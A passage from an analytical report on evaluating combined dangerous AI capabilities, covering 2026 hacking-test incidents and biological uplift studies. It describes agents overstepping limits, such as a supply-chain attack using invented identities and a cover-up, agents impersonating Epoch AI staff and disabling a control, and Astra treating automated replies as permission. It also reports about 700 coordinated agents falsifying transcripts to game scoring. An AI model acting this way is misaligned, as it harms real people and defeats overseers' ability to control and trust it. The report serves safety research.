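Most ranges, like other hacking tests, have no people to deceive. The main exception was an accident in July 2026, when agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the range.

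AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, so ordinary users would get less help with hacking than AISI did. Those safeguards may not protect companies for long. The Decoder reported that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a method that got around GPT-5.5's safeguards on every harmful hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects models with published weights to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and users can remove the safeguards from those models.

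Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's warning that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also warned that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security quotes him as saying that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

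The small number of runs adds uncertainty. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and even 12 in 12 are compatible with a rate somewhat below 80%. Cheating can also distort the scores, and AISI has found it in all of its hacking evaluations.

### One value out of four

Even a perfect range, with defenders, employees and thousands of runs, would provide only one of the four values in the interaction formula. It would measure how often an agent succeeds with both planning and hacking, but not how much of that success depends on having the two together. Imagine two models that each complete 60% of attacks, and suppose evaluators could weaken either ability without affecting the other:

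| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities strong | 60% | 60% |
| Only hacking strong | 5% | 50% |
| Only planning strong | 5% | 10% |
| Both abilities weak | 0% | 0% |
| Interaction | +50 points | 0 |

The two models would get the same score on the range. In the first model, almost all of the risk comes from combining the two abilities, so weakening either one would prevent most attacks. In the second, the risks from each ability add together, and the model could still complete half of its attacks if its planning were weakened.

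Scores on isolated tasks don't measure hacking skill alone, because some of these tasks take a human expert eight hours or more and so also require a good deal of planning. In AISI's tests, Mythos completed all six of the longest isolated tasks on every attempt. Comparing an older model with a newer one doesn't separate hacking from planning either. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, but Astra is probably better at both, and nobody has tested a model with Astra's hacking skill and Sol's planning ability.

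## Hacking combined with deceiving people: incidents and simulations of 2026

In AISI's accident of July 2026, agents in a hacking test targeted real people. Evaluators rarely get to see what agents do when they can deceive someone as well as attack a computer. In September, AISI reported that it had recreated this kind of attack in a simulation. Agents also combined several skills in two other incidents that year: an intrusion at Hugging Face and a series of attempts on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

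### The attack on an open-source project

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs on the two ranges, including 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Both were standard in its hacking tests at the time.

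In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI hadn't authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they weren't 19 separate attacks.

That agent tried a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. The attack went roughly like this:

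1. The agent picked a public open-source project and researched the people who maintain it.
2. It wrote malicious code and submitted it to the project as a proposed change.
3. It invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change.
4. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

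The maintainer refused the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit Demir.

As part of the same effort, the agent sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. AISI had never seen an agent try social engineering on real people before. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

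The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but they think some of the attempts came close to succeeding. An attentive person stopped those attempts, and a more capable agent might have fooled that person.

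### What separate tests would have recorded

Each stage of the attack drew on different abilities, and evaluators who tested hacking or persuasion alone would have seen only parts of it:

| Stage | Abilities | Hacking test without people | Persuasion test without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a route outside the exercise | Planning | An unsolved exercise | Nothing |
| Writing malicious code that looks innocent | Hacking | Possibly a success | Nothing |
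| Choosing a maintainer and inventing identities | Planning, persuasion | Nothing | Part of it, if the model may choose its target and role |
| Pressing the maintainer to approve the code | Hacking, persuasion | Nothing | The messages, without the code they were about |
| Covering up after the challenge | Planning, persuasion | Nothing | Part of it, in a long enough conversation |

On a closed network, evaluators would probably have recorded the episode as another failure to solve the range. A persuasion test would have resembled the later stages more closely, but the maintainer was judging the code as well as the messages. Once Demir had identified the malware, support from fake accounts was of little use.

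AISI already had evidence that AI systems persuade well. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from AISI and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Asking for a donation is quite different from asking a programmer to approve suspicious code, which is the step where the July attack failed. AISI had measured hacking and persuasion separately, with impressive results for both, but still didn't anticipate how far the agents would go when they could use the two together.

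The failure also doesn't show which skill the agent lacked. It might have hidden the malware from Demir if it were better at hacking, or won the maintainer's approval before anybody looked closely if it were more persuasive.

### Why the agents left the exercise

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. According to AISI, they were trying to solve the range and kept looking for other ways when the obvious ones failed.

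AISI had accidentally made this more likely. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to wrongly conclude that it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the challenge. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But this can't be the full explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way with the instructions it needed to solve the range as intended. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering or to use the internet only for downloading tools. With earlier models, it hadn't been clear that such instructions were necessary.

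AISI calls the evidence so far mixed on whether the agents knew their targets were real, and it plans an independent review with METR. The answer affects what developers should fix, because clearer information about its surroundings might stop an agent from lying to someone it takes for a fictional character, but won't stop one that knowingly lies to a real person to finish a test.

If OpenAI's account of another incident is right, agents have made the first kind of mistake. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website during an evaluation by Irregular. The model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an error had left it connected. According to OpenAI, the model took the website for part of the simulation.

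### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI then used lessons from earlier incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the tests were entirely simulated, so the model couldn't affect live systems. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, after which the model proposed an attack on targets that weren't part of the test. In a complete attack, it found a suitable piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented several identities. It used these identities first to make harmless contributions and then to post comments supporting the malicious change, until the reviewer in the simulation approved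 it. Astra also used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, much as the agent in July had tried to discredit Demir.

The three models that AISI compared completed such an attack at very different rates:

| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI also rewrote the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. According to Punto Informatico, Astra's reasoning justified the attack as harmless or not forbidden.

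Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Many of these attacks might never happen in a company where a person reads and refuses such requests. But asking offers little protection where agents run unattended and receive automatic replies, as is common in testing.

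The simulated setting limits what we can infer from the 29.2% rate. AISI's main concern is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result, which could bias the rate in either direction. A model that treats its setting as a probable test might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely because no real people would be harmed in a test.

The rate also depends on how suspicious the simulated reviewer is. In July, a real maintainer received a warning from a stranger and refused the code. A simulation without anyone like Demir would make the same attack easier. Astra also started each run with a record of failure, so the rate applies only after the ordinary routes have failed, and most tasks never reach that point. AISI still thinks Astra could attempt this behaviour outside a simulation.

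### Ability and willingness in the same figure

The 29.2% combines propensity with capability. Astra could have attempted the attack in every run and succeeded 29.2% of the time, or attempted it in half the runs and succeeded in 58% of those. The two cases call for different remedies. Training the model to be less willing to attack would help in both, but a more suspicious reviewer would matter most if the model tried every time.

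The same problem affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed the attack about 4.6 times less often. Some of that difference is probably due to capability. On Irregular's whole-attack tests, Astra's success rate was about 2.2 times Sol's. If its advantage in supply-chain attacks were the same, Astra would also have to try about twice as often to account for the whole gap. This is only an illustration, since the scenarios are different, and the answer depends heavily on which capability test one chooses:

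- On isolated network attacks, Irregular found an average success rate of 100% for Astra and 94% for Sol, which would leave nearly all of the gap to propensity.
- On Zero Energy, which has no real users to deceive, Astra always succeeded and Sol never did, so capability alone could explain a gap of any size.

AISI's result for GPT-5.5 is even harder to interpret, because a model that never completes an attack may be unwilling to try or may try and fail. Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by telling each model to carry out the attack in the same simulation. If the model complied, its success rate would measure its ability, and comparing that rate with the original one would show how much the original result depended on willingness.

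By contrast, OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that, in the company's own tests, the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct, because a model can break rules less often and still complete serious attacks more often. Suppose one model breaks a rule in 10% of tasks and completes a serious attack in 10% of those cases, while another breaks a rule in 6% of tasks and completes a serious attack in 40% of those cases. The first completes serious attacks in 1% of tasks and the second in 2.4%.

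That can't fully explain the disagreement, because AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activities for Astra when it included those that fell short of a complete attack. The two organisations probably put the model in different situations. A low average over many situations can hide a high rate in one of them, such as a hard task that the model has already failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

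AISI's figure probably understates the misuse risk from a model with its safeguards removed, because a criminal would instruct the model to try. Unless Astra tried in every run, its success rate in the same simulation would be higher than 29.2% under instruction.

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face also began with a hacking test, but the agents' main advantage there was coordination. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. The agents were based on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a particularly persistent internal model. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be exploited, which the benchmark's makers hadn't realised.

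Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of others on a server they all used to install software, and turned part of it into a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

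The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they misunderstood how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't use this method because they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scoring program would check how each agent had obtained its flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the cheat would have worked. Instead, the agents began a large effort to fool or tamper with the scoring, which led to the attack.

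*Dead drops in public*, a sponsored SC Media article by a threat intelligence team, describes the agents' goal as getting the solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents were trying to get a better score. They went ahead with the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

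One agent did much of the organising. It split the problem into several approaches and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this organiser. The agents also adopted conventions for pausing work, vetoing it and recording who was responsible. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. This coordination let the group reach milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

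A simple calculation shows how much sharing can add. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making each of them:

| Arrangement | Chance that some agent ends up with all three |
|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in a billion |
| 1,200 agents that can't communicate | About 1 in a million |
| 1,200 agents that share every discovery | About 1 in 3 |

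Adding more agents or letting them talk would achieve little without the other. An evaluation that runs one agent at a time would measure only the first row, and even a very large number of isolated runs would measure only the second. (Real agents based on the same model tend to have the same ideas, so the gain from numbers would be smaller than the table suggests.)

In this account, the agents mainly tried to deceive the scoring system rather than people. They wrongly expected it to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. Even small falsifications matter because evaluators rely on transcripts to find out what an agent did.

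The investigation had several weaknesses. The researchers had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could redact confidential information, although the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

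OpenAI had disabled its usual safety classifiers for the test and made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI maintains that its product safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The intrusion is therefore better evidence of what coordinated agents can do than of what customers' agents are likely to do.

### Impersonation at Epoch AI

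In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents with their normal safeguards on would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to the company, the safeguards were on, so disabled safeguards can't explain what happened.

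According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website on 20 October, looking for administrators' passwords and private evaluation records. Epoch AI's staff noticed and opened a hotline where the agents could write to them. In three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests to a decoy set up by Epoch AI, and they sent 487 messages. In some messages they posed as real Epoch AI employees, and in others as engineers or reviewers who needed the data.

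Trajectory Labs discovered the activity in its transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. They agreed to continue on a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were using a copy, then found the real site and connected to it, presumably because the answers would be there. This is evidence against the idea that agents attack real systems only because they mistake them for simulated ones.

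The agents also built a shared message board, as the agents at OpenAI had done. One used it to share a method for breaking into a deliberately weakened copy of the site, and another used that method to obtain passwords and complete its task. Some agents posed as employees to persuade an AI assistant to reveal protected data. In a final set of tests without a network connection, agents tried to switch off a fake control that appeared to be blocking their access, and succeeded in all three complete runs.

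Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hasn't verified this independently. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, and that the company admits mistakes, including not getting Epoch AI's permission first. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the company suspended the tests on 2 November.

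In AISI's July incident, the agent had to both hack and deceive, because it needed a person to accept its code. At Epoch AI, the two skills were substitutes, since agents could have obtained the records either by breaking into the site or by talking an employee into handing them over. The second route existed only because Epoch AI had opened a hotline. An agent's persuasive ability adds no risk to an attack like this one if the target gives it no one to talk to.

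### From incidents to a rate

One well-documented incident is enough to show that agents can combine hacking with deception without being told to, but estimating how often they do so is much harder. In AISI's exercise, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%). These figures aren't reliable estimates of the models' usual rates, because some tasks had faulty instructions and the runs weren't independent. Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

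Nobody can calculate how often these incidents happen outside a single exercise, because the total number of runs is unknown. Developers and testers run huge numbers of agents and disclose the cases they notice. AISI noticed its own incident after three days of activity, when one agent's internet traffic looked odd, and is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Successful deception is also harder to notice than failed deception, so failures may be overrepresented among the known cases.

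The disclosed incidents are probably also a poor guide to how common deception is compared with plain hacking. Help Net Security lists two other cases from 2026, one in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations and one in which an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and mentions no attempt to deceive anyone in either. But an intrusion leaves evidence in the victim's logs, whereas someone who answers a convincing message may never learn that an AI system wrote it.

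Even a perfectly measured rate wouldn't show whether the combination is superadditive. If Astra's 29.2% is accurate and neither ability ever makes an attack fail, the interaction could be anywhere from +29.2 to −29.2 percentage points. It would be +29.2 if Astra needed both hacking and deception every time, and −29.2 if either ability alone would have produced the same rate.

Knowing how the attack works narrows this range. An agent that can't hack has no malicious code to plant unless it can copy malware from somewhere else, so the risk from deception alone should be close to zero. The interaction is then 29.2 points minus the rate Astra would reach by hacking alone. That rate can't be negative, so the interaction is at most 29.2 points. But an inattentive reviewer might approve well-disguised code even if no invented identities vouched for it. The interaction would be about 24 points if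 that happened in 5% of runs, but only about 4 if it happened in 25%. In the second case, most of the risk would remain even if the model never deceived anyone.

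## Weapons knowledge combined with planning and laboratory work

An agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, but a biological or chemical attack also requires someone to work with physical materials. The attacker usually needs enough scientific knowledge to choose an approach, a plan for the order of the work, the materials and equipment, and the practical skill to do each step correctly.

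A question-and-answer test measures weapons knowledge but not planning or laboratory work. The test writer has already decided what matters, so the model doesn't have to plan, and nobody has to obtain or handle materials. Much laboratory skill is also tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A bread recipe gives the quantities and the oven temperature, but a beginner can't tell whether the dough feels right. Test writers can ask a model about tacit knowledge, but a correct answer doesn't show that a beginner would have known to ask or could act on the answer.

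Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Researchers had already started to test longer parts of the pathway, beginning with written plans.

### Plans and protocols

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early test that combined weapons knowledge with planning. RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to play attackers planning a biological attack, and compared plans made with and without AI models. It concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".

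Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating this finding as conclusive. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* highlights that the method was sensitive to who was in each team. With only 15 teams, one or two unusually good ones could hide a real effect or create a false one. The RAND researchers wanted future tests to include more models and people. Experts also had to judge whether the plans would have worked, because nobody carried them out.

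Later studies mostly measured narrower tasks than planning a whole attack, and they used better models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI grades protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. It also had some protocols tested in a laboratory to check the grading.

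Having 4.7 times the odds isn't the same as being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the size of the improvement depends on how many people succeed without the model:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with 4.7 times the odds | Increase in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 times |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 times |
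| 70% | 92% | 1.3 times |

The effect is large in the first two rows and in another study of work done entirely on computers, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, published by Scale AI. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but no models had attempted four of the problem sets, and novices with models did better than them on three.

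### The laboratory trial

Neither of those results shows whether a novice could do the physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot study in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure, using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. The first large test came a few months later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

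The researchers gave 77 participants internet access and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone received safety training and four hours of training in using AI models, but no instruction in laboratory work. Participants had to work out how to do each task themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

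The trial had five tasks. The first was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together formed the core sequence a person would need to complete to make a virus from its genetic code. The last task was a measurement. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the core sequence as the main outcome.

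| Outcome | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. They may have helped participants grow cells, although the difference in success rates could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was slightly larger and statistically significant, as 79.7% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without. Participants with models also completed this task about six days sooner.

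When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the group with models than of the group without them completed each of 21 steps. The models seem to have helped people get started and make more progress, even though they didn't help more people finish. That could matter a lot outside the trial, where an attacker might have more than eight weeks.

### What nine completions can rule out

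Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence. If two more participants with models had completed it, their group's rate would have been 7.8%, ahead of the other group's. The ratio of the two groups' completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

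At the usual confidence level, the trial does rule out a fivefold increase, but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

The trial had so little power because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The results clearly contradict these predicted rates, since a group with a true completion rate of 27% would almost never produce only 4 completions among 77 novices. But the predicted ratios between the two groups, a little over two, are still within the confidence interval.

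To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI assistance makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the models help at all at 85.5%. This estimate uses more of the evidence than the nine completions do, but it is less reliable than a planned analysis because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. (Its upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.)

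The trial gives little support to the idea that the effect of 1.42 on a single task multiplies over a whole pathway. If it applied at each of three necessary steps, a novice would be 2.9 times as likely to complete all three, or between 0.4 and 18 times as likely using the ends of the interval. But the estimated effect on the core sequence in the same statistical model is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This is probably because the hardest tasks determined who finished. More than half of the participants succeeded at growing cells, so extra help with that task could do little for people who then got stuck on assembling DNA.

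### Why help on paper didn't become help in the laboratory

The models could give participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use for the assembly task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but their requests were correct about as often. AISI found a similar weakness in a test without human participants. By late 2025, the best models could find the separate pieces of a DNA design in online databases but had trouble putting the whole design together.

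Novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. About 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph to them, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

More practice with the models might have improved the results, but the evidence is mixed. In the trial, people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells. AISI reports that, in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Determined novices may both ask more questions and work harder, so AISI's finding doesn't establish that the extra questions helped.

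The two main results are compatible because a model can make it much easier to write a feasible protocol and still be of little help to a person who can't carry it out. Suppose a model raises the chance of writing a feasible protocol from 40% to 76%, as in the table above. For a novice with a 5% chance of carrying it out, the overall chance of success rises from 2% to 3.8%. For a trained person with a 50% chance, it rises from 20% to 38%, an increase ten times as large. The protocol study may therefore be more informative about the risk from people who already have laboratory skills, although AISI tested people without them.

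Hong and colleagues also left out important parts of a real pathway. They supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Many participants would probably have failed to set up a laboratory themselves. But a model might help with these missing steps, since finding suppliers and organising a project are closer to the written work that models do well. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

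### From test scores to a judgement at OpenAI

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI starts from a hypothesis about the bottleneck. It thinks that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore tests whether Astra can answer questions about these things, and compares most of the scores with those of experts:

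| Subject of the questions | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that refuses may know the answer. Astra passed three of the four thresholds by this count, but would have passed only two without the adjustment. As a precaution, OpenAI treats it as High. Its true score on tacit knowledge is between 63% and 90%, so nobody can tell from this test whether it matches the experts.

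None of the four tests involves laboratory work, only questions about it. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because they scored highly on tests like these, but using the models made little difference to whether participants finished. High scores are therefore a reason for caution, which is how OpenAI uses them, but they're weak evidence that a novice would succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

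For the Critical level, OpenAI asks whether the model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or do all the engineering without people. It used four new or retained tests of how well Astra predicts the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra missed the threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it isn't Critical. This rule-out argument works only if attackers need the missing ability and can't get it elsewhere. OpenAI set three of the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and describes all four as preliminary.

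SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave Astra longer tasks. In one, an agent had to rebuild biological AI models from the papers that described them. A version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The task requires planning as well as knowledge, but is done on a computer.

### From test scores to a judgement at Anthropic

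Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons cover longer parts of the pathway. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons of these types and use them. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to take a new weapon from design to use.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident about whether the model has CB-1 capabilities. The company treats the model as if it does, because Opus 5 is more capable than earlier models that it already treated that way. The model's scores on two long virology tasks support this choice. It scored 0.802 on one, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and 0.872 on the other, well above it. But Anthropic did not require proof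 that a novice could succeed before deciding to apply the safeguards.

The CB-2 judgement relied much more on a test of planning. On the automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then gave each model a harmless research project to run by itself. Each had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and carry out the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one human protein but not to a nearly identical one.

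Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different settings. One run produced 17 unranked designs after dropping half the goal, and the other produced no designs and gave no output for its last eight hours. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

Two models with similar scores on separate tasks performed very differently on a whole project, much as some models did on cyber ranges. One run of one model and two of another are too few to establish how large the difference is, and the released version of Opus 5 might have done better than the early version. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't repeated the experiment on a large scale, but it treated the result as important evidence that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 in this domain and so doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold.

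That reasoning depends on an uncertain judgement that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic decided that the newer Mythos 5.1 also falls short of CB-2, again "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic skipped studies with human participants for Opus 5 because it didn't expect the model to be more dangerous than Mythos 5. For models that might be more dangerous, it uses uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge how much its answers would help. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists both methods, with one uplift trial on writing a virology protocol and another on a catastrophic scenario. The scenario trial is closer to RAND's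 2024 exercise because a scenario can include several stages of an attack.

Human studies can reveal weaknesses that automated tests miss, but they depend on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. The reviewers found that Anthropic based this conclusion mostly on red-teaming in which the model did not show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated advice. They estimate that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also object that no independent organisation checked the conclusion, and suspect that one automated test gave the model too little computing power to show its full ability.

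There is generally less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological weapons. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming with Opus 5. OpenAI prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and it uses the biological results to rate the combined biological and chemical category. A chemical attack may have different bottlenecks, so a virology test could be a poor predictor of how much a model would help with one.

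### Adding persuasion or hacking

The biology tests in the system cards for Opus 5 and Astra don't require the model to persuade anyone or break into a network. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical weapons, but it assesses the two separately and doesn't rate how much each adds to the other. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a separate chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers the threat, the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the overall risk. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a human uplift study of hacking that RAND carried out for AISI, separately from its biological exercise.

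Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and didn't let participants post on forums, because help from an expert would have spoiled the comparison. This meant participants couldn't persuade anyone to help them. A real attacker could ask for advice under a false pretext, and a persuasive model might make those requests more convincing. If most participants mainly lacked practical skill, help from a trained person might have mattered more than any written answer.

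Tests of acquisition are the closest the system cards come to such a combination. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and Anthropic tests whether a model could get around this screening. Opus 5 stayed below the lowest level of concern, and Anthropic isn't confident that differences between models on this test would carry over to the real world. SecureBio ran a related test on Astra without its usual refusals and gave one response full marks for the first time, but its experts weren't sure the approach would work in practice. These tests require the model to get past an automatic check, not to persuade a person who can ask questions or refuse the order.

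Adding such a person to a test would create safety problems. Evaluators would be rewarding an agent for obtaining dangerous materials by deception. The agent might also approach a real supplier, since the agents in AISI's July 2026 hacking exercise contacted real people when they couldn't solve the task as intended.

Another problem is that publishing a successful result would show attackers which combination works. AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks, so a government could have run a joint test without announcing it.

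Resources are the biggest constraint in studies with human participants. Hong and colleagues needed two groups of about 75 people for eight weeks to study a single factor. Adding persuasion as a second factor would take four groups, or about 300 people at the same group size. Even that would probably be too few with completion rates near 6%.

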